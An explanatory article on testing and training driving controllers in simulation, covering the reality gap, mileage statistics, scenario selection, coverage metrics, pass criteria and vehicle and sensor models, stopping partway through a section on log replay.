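# Testing and training AI controllers in simulated scenarios, and calibrating the simulations against real data

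## What scenario testing in simulation is and why it is needed

Scenario testing in simulation runs control software in a computer model of the world to find out how it behaves in chosen situations before anyone relies on it in the real world. The software under test is a controller, a program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions that change it. Examples include programs that drive cars, fly drones, set the dose of an insulin pump or operate a computer on a person's behalf. Developers also train controllers in simulation, where early mistakes hurt nobody. Driving has the largest literature, and even one of its simplest cases, a car braking for a pedestrian, involves most of the difficulties.

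A scenario describes a setting, the actors in it and how events unfold over time. For example, a car approaches a parked van on a two-lane street at dusk, and a pedestrian walks out from behind the van. The scenarios worth testing depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers intend the controller to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. Tests for a robotaxi service that operates only in Phoenix can leave out snow.

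Most of the relevant tests are closed-loop, meaning that the controller's actions change what it observes next. If the simulated car brakes, the next camera frame shows the pedestrian from where a slower car would be. An open-loop test feeds the controller a fixed recording. If the recording comes from a car whose human driver braked in time, the images show the view from a slowing car whatever the controller commands. The test can reveal that the software failed to detect a pedestrian, but it cannot show whether a late or weak response would have ended in a collision. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, that the two methods can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

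Every simulator approximates the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle, so what happens in simulation can differ from what happens in the corresponding real situation. This difference is called the reality gap. Engineers can measure it only with field data, which are measurements from real operation or physical tests.

The work follows a fairly settled order. Engineers list the scenarios the controller will face within its ODD and decide what counts as a pass in each. They build a simulator, calibrate it by setting its parameters so that its output matches field data, and validate it against measurements they didn't use for calibration. Once they have some confidence in the simulator, they use it to train the controller, search for scenarios in which it fails, and estimate how often it would fail in use. After release, they watch for changes in the vehicle, software or traffic that make the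 earlier results out of date. When they find such a change, they return to the list of scenarios and repeat the process.

UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules require makers of automated driving systems to demonstrate sound design through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global technical regulation, also lists monitoring after release and a safety case as requirements. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

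### Why road mileage cannot supply the evidence

Without simulation, a car's safety has to be measured by driving it on real roads and counting the crashes. This is impractical for the worst outcomes, which are so rare that a clean record proves little unless the car has driven a very long way.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

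(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%, though the true rate may be far lower. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule, which they credit to Hanley, whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for samples larger than 30.

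In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, counting each mile as a trial. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles (about 440 million km), which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

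That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record and tests only whether the car is no worse than human drivers. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is safer. If the car is only 5% safer, that rises to 215 billion miles. More common events require far fewer miles. At the human rate for reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, the perfect-record test takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months of driving for the fleet.

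The benchmark has hardly changed since. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving mileage, however, has grown. Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation.

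Those miles include a death, so they do not show that Waymo's fatality rate is below the national one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (Tucson.com, 2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by an oncoming car. The national rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so this one counts too. With one death, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, the expected number of deaths at which there is a 5% chance of seeing one or none. If that was the only fatal crash, the upper bound for Waymo is roughly 1.7 per 100 million miles, still above the national figure. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it says it has too few miles to detect a difference.

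The same miles do support strong conclusions about more common harms. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. But this evidence comes only after the public has shared the road with the cars, and it pools many software releases, so it cannot establish that the next one is safe. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

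One objection to the mileage calculation is that it assumes nothing is known about the car except the distance driven. A reliability researcher made this point on the System Safety mailing list, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that no company would put a vehicle on the road without extensive precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence it had at the start. The objection is fair, but the same researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a run of safe driving depends heavily on what the developer could justify beforehand. The developer has to base that earlier confidence on evidence other than road driving.

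Kalra and Paddock list simulation, scenario testing and pilot studies among the methods that should supplement test driving, but warn that even all of these together may leave a car's safety uncertain at release. A real car may drive a very long way before a pedestrian steps out at just the wrong distance, and when it happens somebody is in danger. A simulator can stage the event repeatedly, vary it slightly each time and run many copies in parallel. The 3/n rule still applies, but n can be much larger, and ten thousand runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. Turning that into a rate per kilometre takes rare-event estimation, which also requires an estimate of how often the situation arises. The bound covers failures in the simulator, and it applies to the road only as far as the simulator behaves like the road.

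### What is real in each kind of test

A test can mix real and simulated parts, and engineers name the common mixtures after the most realistic thing "in the loop". In a model-in-the-loop test, even the driving logic is a computational model. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software against a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, typically the electronic control unit that will run the software in the car. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car moves, usually on an empty track, while some or all of its surroundings are virtual.

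| Test | Driving software | Onboard computer | Car and brakes | What the sensors report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Model | Simulated or absent | Simulated | Simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated or absent | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Usually real | Real | Partly or wholly simulated |
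| Track or road test | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The fourth row, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, is the important one for the braking car because it puts real tyres on real asphalt, while the pedestrian can still be virtual. In the first three kinds of test, the grip between tyre and road is a number someone entered. A vehicle-in-the-loop test on a dry track still doesn't show how the car would brake in rain.

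The labels are also less precise than the table suggests. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that they do not specify which components are simulated, and propose recording six separately: the road and its conditions, the other actors, perception, localization (the estimate of the car's own position), actuation (steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics), and the control computer with its software. Without that breakdown, readers lack most of the information they need to judge a "vehicle-in-the-loop result".

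### A car braking for a pedestrian

A car travels at speed v. The controller takes a time t to detect a pedestrian and apply the brakes, during which the car covers v·t at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes a further v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 s, the car travels 3 m before it starts to brake. On a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², it needs another 7.1 m to stop, for a total of 10.1 m. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the braking distance grows to 10 m and the total to 13 m.

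If the pedestrian is 12 m ahead, a car simulated with dry grip stops with almost 2 m to spare, and the engineer records a pass. On the wet road, the real car, running the same software and braking at the same moment, reaches the pedestrian at about 3.2 m/s (11 km/h). The simulation has given the engineer false confidence in the controller. The simulated run doesn't reveal the problem because the result depends on whether the real car can brake at about 5.6 m/s², the minimum needed to stop within 12 m, and the engineer assumed that it could when choosing the grip.

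The reverse error is a false alarm, where the controller fails in simulation but passes in reality. If the engineer sets the simulator for wet grip and the road is dry, the simulated car hits the pedestrian while the real one stops at 10.1 m. Nobody gets hurt, but a team may spend weeks fixing a fault that exists only in the simulator. Reducing one error can increase the other. Assuming a wet road everywhere would remove this case of false confidence, but it would fail the car in dry conditions that it handles well.

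Both errors occur in physical experiments. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around an indoor track and repeated the runs with different parts simulated. Their hardest layout had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A controller that located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them completed all eight software-in-the-loop runs. On the real track it failed in four of eight runs, with two collisions and two departures from the lane. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. This traced the failures to perception, because the simulated sensor had been less noisy than the real one. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which used a real car but simulated sensor signals, reproduced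 only part of the problem. The car failed in two of eight runs, and its collision was with a different obstacle from the one hit on the real track. A mixed-reality version, which inserted virtual objects into the real sensor stream, reproduced the four failures.

For a second controller, a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, the simulator erred in the opposite direction on the same layout. The network left the lane in all five simulated runs but in none of the five real ones. In an unfamiliar room with a different track, it completed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones. The simulator therefore understated this controller's performance in one room and overstated it in the other, so no single correction for optimism would have fixed both errors.

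These results come from a small number of runs with a toy-sized car, so they do not give error rates for full-size vehicles. They suggest that inaccurate grip, the flaw in the pedestrian example, may be the easier kind of flaw to deal with. On average, the simulated car stopped in about 12% less distance than the real one, but this difference was 2 cm, which is smaller than the scatter between runs. The failures that the simulator missed came mainly from what the car perceived.

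## Listing the scenarios and deciding what counts as a pass

An ODD might cover city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, at any hour, in light fog but not in snow. It doesn't list the events that could happen under those conditions, so engineers testing a controller have to work them out, describe each one precisely enough for a simulator to run, and write a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

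*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo listed its test scenarios before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The engineers combined types of road user, where each one starts and ends up, signs and signals, road features, and manoeuvres. They removed combinations that the ODD excludes or that cannot produce a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right and so never cross paths. They then added complications to the rest, such as an obstructed view, a steep slope or a low sun, and checked the list against crash databases for types of crash they had missed.

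Waymo already had a list of scenarios from its service in the Phoenix suburbs, so much of the work was finding out which ones a dense city would add. Recorded driving showed that groups of more than 20 pedestrians within 10 seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close and fast 17 times as often in the two city centres. So the engineers staged pedestrians breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

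### From a sentence to a runnable test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, a scheme that Kusano and colleagues trace to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving. A functional scenario is a description in words, like the earlier one of a pedestrian walking out from behind a parked van. A logical scenario turns that description into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, and only then can a simulator run it. The pedestrian case might look like this:

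| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Five values to test | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed (m/s) | 6–14 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 |
| Distance when the pedestrian steps out (m) | 8–24 | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 12 |
| Braking the road allows (m/s²) | 4–8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Pedestrian's height (m) | 1.0–1.8 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.2 |
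| Light | Daylight to unlit night | Sun, overcast, dusk, lit night, unlit night | Dusk |

A full grid runs every combination of parameter values. With six parameters of five values each, that is 5⁶ = 15,625 tests for one functional scenario. Each extra parameter with five values multiplies the total by five, so ten parameters need about 9.8 million tests, a problem engineers call the parameter explosion. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of the objects in their scenarios could make the set hundreds to thousands of times larger.

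Pairwise testing shrinks the grid by requiring only that every pair of values, such as 10 m/s with dusk, occurs in at least one test. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 375. Each test covers 15 combinations, so the engineer needs at least 25 tests, and in this case 25 are enough. Ten parameters need fewer than 50 tests.

Running only the 25 tests loses little if each failure depends on only one or two parameters. The wet-road collision in the earlier braking example depends on speed, distance and braking together, because at 10 m/s and 12 m it happens only with the two lowest braking values in the table. The 25 tests include that speed and distance together exactly once, with only one of the five braking values, so they are more likely to miss the collision than to find it. They will find failures that depend only on speed and distance,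 such as the one at 14 m/s and 8 m, where the car cannot stop on any surface in the table.

Waymo relies more on judgement about which details matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, a third or fourth lane on the far side probably changes nothing, so the engineers don't vary the number of lanes. They do vary the parked cars that hide the driveway, because those probably matter. This keeps the set of scenarios small enough to run within weeks, and because the set is fixed, Waymo can compare one software release with the next. Automated search, which picks new scenarios based on where the controller performs poorly, makes that comparison harder but can find failures that nobody anticipated.

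The ranges also need to be justified, because no test in the grid goes beyond them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and researchers have tried to work out what is foreseeable from traffic data. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews a method that fits a distribution to each parameter and treats the range containing 99% of it as foreseeable. This method assumes that the parameters are independent. If pedestrians who step out close to a car also tend to be running, it will misjudge how often the two occur together. Newer methods drop the assumption or model the extreme values directly. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) starts with categories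 of scenario rather than parameters, and counts how many times each category occurs per hour of driving.

### What each source of scenarios misses

Expert hazard analysis starts from ways things could go wrong, so it can produce scenarios that nobody has recorded. It misses whatever the experts didn't think of, and outsiders struggle to find these gaps unless the experts wrote down their assumptions.

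Crash records contain events that actually hurt people. However, police reports and later investigations give little detail about how everyone was moving before the crash, and many minor crashes never reach a database. Kusano and colleagues fill some of the gaps with studies that used cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars to record driving, including near-crashes. They assume that people will keep making the same mistakes around automated cars. That seems reasonable for the other driver's part in a conflict, but records of human crashes don't include mistakes that only software makes, such as braking for a picture of a person on the side of a bus.

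Recorded driving provides realistic movements and evidence of how often they occur, but it contains very few emergencies. Waymo's recordings from the two cities had so few real conflicts that the engineers looked for situations that could lead to one. For example, they used pedestrian density as a proxy for the chance of a conflict with a group crossing the street. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review on hazards that arise without any component failing, found that methods based on recordings produce realistic scenarios, while methods that combine elements or optimise for difficulty produce artificial ones. Varying the parameters of a recording can also create situations that were not in the data.

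Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that language models can turn a written description into a runnable test with much less manual work. They warn that a scenario can read well and still contain movements no vehicle could make, and that researchers have no standard measure of scenario quality. Generated scenarios also come without frequencies, so an engineer who asks for a hundred strange pedestrian encounters gets no indication of which happen every week and which never happen. Unusual events that people rarely write about may be missing here too.

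### Standards, file formats and shared databases

PEGASUS also sorted the contents of a scenario into layers, which work as a checklist. The six-layer version covers the road and its signs; roadside structures such as buildings and barriers; temporary changes such as roadworks; movable objects, including the van and the pedestrian; the weather and light; and digital information such as maps and messages from traffic signals. The pedestrian table above, for example, has no parameter for roadworks or for an error in the car's map.

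The International Organization for Standardization addresses the same topics in five standards. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, and ISO 34502 sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation. ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, ISO 34504 how to categorise and tag scenarios, and ISO 34505 how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

Engineers need a common file format to move a scenario between simulators, such as the widely used ASAM OpenSCENARIO XML. A related language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets them describe scenarios more abstractly and leave some details unspecified. Software can check whether a file follows the format, but a file that does may still describe a scenario that makes no sense. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of two vehicles driving through each other, and recommend playing the scenario back and watching it.

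Several organisations run scenario databases, such as Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). Each typically covers a limited area and uses its own structure. SUNRISE, an EU-funded project, built a layer that lets users search several databases at once while each stays with its owner. Its wider safety assurance framework then turns the search results into concrete tests, assigns them to simulation, track or road, and feeds the outcomes into a safety case. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well a selection of scenarios represents an ODD. Pooling databases fills a gap in one only if another covers it.

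### What a coverage score measures

Coverage is the extent to which a set of scenarios spans the ODD. de Gelder and colleagues distinguish it from completeness, which concerns whether each scenario contains the details it needs. Those details depend on the controller. For example, a description that omits the colour of a car is incomplete if the software reacts differently to cars of different colours, but may be fine if the software ignores colour.

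A useful coverage measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails this test because it has no upper limit. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose a measure based on tags, which are labels such as "wet road" or "vehicle on the left". Let N(L, C) be the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L, and let n be the number wanted for each combination. Then

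coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every tag and category. The cap at n stops a surplus in one place from hiding a shortage in another. Suppose an engineer wants ten examples each of pedestrians crossing and cars cutting in, on both dry and wet roads. The database has 500 dry crossings, 5 wet crossings, 800 dry cut-ins and 10 wet cut-ins. The score is (10 + 5 + 10 + 10)/40 = 87.5%, and the five missing wet crossings are easy to spot.

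The researchers tried the measure on HighD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and applied 18 tags. With n = 10, coverage was 100%. But the percentage is calculated only over the listed tags, which describe cars and trucks, their positions and their movements. No tag refers to a pedestrian, an animal or a lost load, so the database could lack all three and still score 100%.

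Tests can also miss combinations of the listed parameters. Some coverage measures are calculated for each parameter separately. Five tests would fully cover the pedestrian table by such a measure, since each test could use a new value for all six parameters, but 15,620 of the 15,625 combinations would remain untested.

One way to find some of what the list lacks is to measure the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario category. For HighD, that share was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no surrounding vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised the share to 100%. That category is reasonable, but it is so broad that it could also cover moments containing something important that nobody has described. Measures of this kind also can't detect situations that are missing from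 the recordings.

### Estimating what the list is missing

The rate at which new types of event still turn up gives an estimate of how much remains unseen. If a team has sorted n recorded events into types, and N₁ of the types have occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁/n.

Suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of all events. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n events is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all types gives the expected value of N₁, the number of types seen exactly once, and dividing by n leaves Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the next event belongs to a type not yet seen is, on average, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is nearly the same. So if 10,000 recorded conflicts include 50 types that occurred once, about 0.5% of future conflicts should be of types not yet seen.

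For rare hazards, the error can be larger than the estimate. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound by the statistician Robbins that limits the average squared error to about 1/n for any distribution, where n is the number of events. With 10,000 events, the typical error is therefore at most one percentage point, which is twice the 0.5% in the example. The real error is often smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no estimator can keep the error small relative to the missing share for every possible distribution.

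Engineers can answer a narrower question more firmly, namely how common any single missed type could be. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 events are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that one particular unseen type makes up more than 0.1% of events. To rule this out for all types at once, the team has to allow for up to 1,000 types of that size, which raises the requirement to about 9,900 events. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops rules for stopping data collection on this basis. In its simulations with many rare types, collection continued far longer under a rule based on the total unseen share. The total is still the right measure if a thousand rare hazards together cause most of the harm. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them to justify high confidence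 may then cost too much.

Waymo checked more directly, by having reviewers compare its existing scenarios with 419 simulations of collisions that might have happened if test drivers had not taken over. The reviewers found no match for 106 of the collisions (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover them. How much this shrank the gap depends on how many of the 106 were one of a kind. If 40 were, the Good–Turing estimate would be that about 40/419, or 10%, of later events of this sort would still be new.

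All these figures depend on how finely the team divides events into types. If "pedestrian from behind a van" and "pedestrian from behind a truck" are separate types, more types will have only one example and the estimated gap will grow. The estimate also assumes that future traffic resembles the recordings.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The simplest pass criterion is that the car doesn't hit anything. This is easy to check, but some collisions are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car doing 10 m/s on a dry road, even a controller with no delay would need 7.1 m to stop, so every controller fails and the test can't separate good ones from bad ones. The criterion also gives the same result to a controller that stops a hand's width from a pedestrian and one that stops with plenty of room.

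Testers must also decide which collisions to count. Waymo leaves out those in which another road user hits only the rear of its car, and those that happen while its car is stationary. It does not estimate whether an evasive manoeuvre would cause a second crash, so a controller may get credit for dangerously swerving around a pedestrian into the next lane. Waymo separately counts collisions in which the estimated chance of serious injury passes a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a car, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

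A safety-distance rule can catch risky driving before any collision. One well-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. In simplified form, a car at speed v behind another at speed u must keep a gap of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where t is the response delay, b is the braking the following car can rely on, and B is the hardest the leading car might brake. With both cars at 20 m/s, t = 0.5 s, b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 25 m. If the engineer assumes b = 7 m/s² instead, it drops to about 14 m. The formula looks objective, but the result depends heavily on a number that someone has to choose. Another car can also cut in and break the rule through no fault of the controller, so the rule has to allow time to restore the gap.

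It is harder still to write a rule for hidden pedestrians. If the rule allows for someone stepping out 3 m ahead from behind any parked van, a car with a delay of 0.3 s and dry-road braking can pass every van at no more than about 17 km/h, but a rule that ignores this possibility gives no protection to a pedestrian who does step out. Regulators face the same choice. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that UN Regulation 157 has specific requirements, such as following distances, that engineers can check numerically, but also a general duty to avoid preventable collisions, which they cannot check until someone defines "preventable".

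One way to define a pass is to ask what a good human driver would have done. European rules compare an automated car with a competent and careful driver but don't define that driver's performance numerically. Waymo uses a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, with response times fitted to human data. To pass, Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and also across all vehicle scenarios and all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. Waymo gives the model faster responses in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes them harder to pass. The software met the criteria for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

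This solves the problem of unavoidable collisions, because the model hits the pedestrian too. The standard is demanding in some respects. No real driver is always attentive, and NIEON gets the best result out of braking, swerving left and swerving right without having to choose in advance. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated NIEON and Waymo's software in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk. Waymo's software removed 93%, and its risk was lower than NIEON's in every case. The sample is small, and Waymo built both the software and the benchmark.

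A more basic objection is that NIEON takes over only once the conflict begins and, as Waymo explains, inherits the tested car's behaviour up to that point. If the controller passes the parked van at 10 m/s where a careful driver would have slowed to 7, NIEON also starts at 10 m/s, and the comparison does not penalise the excess speed. NIEON's results can also change when the car's software changes. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked earlier and had more simulated collisions than the previous one, but the change also altered when NIEON began to react, and the gap between the car and NIEON grew by only one collision. Kusano and colleagues judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it. Scoring by group also allows a car to fail a scenario that NIEON handles, provided it compensates in other scenarios in the group.

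Waymo (2026) now uses a newer model, ReD ("reference driver"), which it says can also represent how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) describes the underlying research. The simulated driver judges the distance of a car ahead by how large it looks and its approach by how fast its apparent size grows, and cannot detect very slow growth. The driver predicts several possible paths for the other car, at first favouring those that obey the rules of the road. As the current plan looks worse, a measure of surprise builds up, and when it passes a threshold the driver picks a new plan from a limited number of options. Moving the foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 s.

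The researchers tuned the model by hand on two situations, one in which a car ahead brakes suddenly and one in which an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at an intersection. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of those of people in a driving simulator.

The model also reproduced human failures. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, most of the human participants crashed, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. This match supports the model as a theory of human behaviour but makes it harder to use as a benchmark, since a controller that crashed in 80% of runs would beat it. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%, so part of the human failure rate comes from planning limits that a computer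 need not share. Lowering the pass mark to human level means accepting failures caused by those limits, but with a higher mark, testers must again decide which collisions a car could have avoided.

A controller may also beat the model by luck. A version that predicted a single future path for the other car avoided every collision in the oncoming-car scenario by swerving early. The researchers note that this worked only because the other car kept going. If it had returned to its own lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash. A fair test therefore has to vary what the other driver does next, so that a controller doesn't pass by luck.

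The published tests all involve other cars. The simulated driver's perception cannot represent the threshold at which people notice someone moving across their path, and it leaves out the effects of weather and poor light. The published model would need both additions before it could serve as the benchmark for a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at dusk.

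## Building the simulation: dynamics, sensors and other actors

A driving simulator repeats a short cycle, often ten times per simulated second. It computes the sensor readings, passes them to the controller, moves the car according to the controller's commands, and then moves the other road users. Each step needs a model, which can be crude or detailed. More detailed models take more computing time and have more parameters to measure, so engineers rarely use the most detailed model for every step.

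### Vehicle dynamics

The stopping-distance formula used earlier treats the car as a point that slows at a constant rate. A simulator that also has to steer can use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each rolls exactly where it points. For a car at speed v with wheelbase L and its front wheel turned by an angle δ, the heading θ changes at the rate

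dθ/dt = (v/L)·tan δ.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to compare planners, the parts of a controller that choose the car's path and speed. The model runs fast and works well for gentle driving, but it doesn't simulate tyres, so it puts no limit on grip. In the model, a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase and its front wheels turned by 5° follows a circle of radius 32 m. At 20 m/s, that takes a sideways acceleration of 20²/32 = 12.5 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road manage perhaps 8 or 9 m/s², so a real car would slide wide. A controller that swerves hard around a pedestrian could therefore pass a test in this simulator but leave the road in reality.

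More detailed models add tyre forces that level off as the tyres start to slip, the shift of weight between wheels, the suspension, and delays in the brakes and steering. Some of these matter even in a straight line. If the braking force builds up steadily over a time τ instead of arriving at once, the stopping distance grows by almost v·τ/2. At 10 m/s with τ = 0.4 s, that is about 2 m, which raises the dry-road stopping distance from 10.1 m to 12.1 m, so the car now just hits the pedestrian at 12 m. The extra detail helps only if the engineers can fit it to measurements, because a guessed tyre curve may be worse than a single well-measured braking rate.

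### What the sensors report

With perfect perception, the simulator gives the controller the true position and speed of every object. This takes little compute and suits tests of the planner alone, but it overstates the performance of some planners more than others. *REINS* (2026) compares two planners on a simulated highway, with and without random noise in everything they observe. When the noise was 10% of each variable's normal spread, one planner's collision rate rose from 5.7% to 8.1% and the other's from 12.8% to 19.9%. Adding noise is still a mild test, because it leaves out hidden objects, map errors, and cases where the software confuses one vehicle with another.

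A perception error model adds more realistic mistakes without simulating the sensors. *CoPEM* (2022) defines it as a model that takes in the true state of the world and returns the state the controller would perceive. One part determines whether the perception software detects each object, and another draws errors in properties such as position from a probability distribution. Both depend on conditions, so a distant object may be less likely to be detected than a nearby one and have a larger error. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues developed a way to fit such models to data and used them to compare cars with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or both.

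The timing of the errors matters as well as their frequency. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, at ten frames per second. Missing two frames in a row delays braking by 0.2 s and adds 2 m to the stopping distance, which is enough to turn the dry-road pass at 12 m into a collision. If the misses are independent, the software has a 1% chance of missing both of the first two frames. If they persist, perhaps because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes, that chance can approach 10%. An error model with the right average but the wrong timing could understate the risk tenfold. An error model also describes only one version of the perception software, so an update can make it out of date.

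Physical sensor models trace light or laser pulses through a virtual scene and produce raw images or lidar points for the real perception software to interpret. An error model can only reproduce errors that someone has already characterised, so engineers need raw sensor data to find out whether, say, low sun makes the software miss a pedestrian. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that the computation required by physical sensor models can keep tests from running in real time, which is a problem when physical hardware is in the loop. One compromise is to run the physical sensor models just long enough to train an error model, then use the error model instead. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that this reduced the computation needed for tests in the CARLA simulator while keeping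 measures of the car's behaviour accurate.

Neural reconstruction builds the virtual scene from recordings of a real street, so engineers don't have to build it by hand. Software adjusts a three-dimensional representation of the street until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. 3D Gaussian splatting, a common version, represents the street as a huge number of small, blurred, coloured blobs. The simulator can then render the street from wherever the tested car goes. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three simulators of this kind, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, to test a controller adapted from the driver-assistance software openpilot.

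The images are most reliable close to the recorded route. Further away, the simulator has to show surfaces that no camera captured, such as the far side of a parked van. *RECAST* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing only how the simulator drew another vehicle, with the same planner and background, changed the planner's results. A crash in a reconstructed scene may therefore result from how the simulator drew a car rather than from poor planning.

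### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest way to move the other road users is log replay, in which each one repeats its recorded movements. The traffic is as realistic as it can be while the tested car does what the recorded car did, but if the tested car does something else, the other road users don't respond to it.

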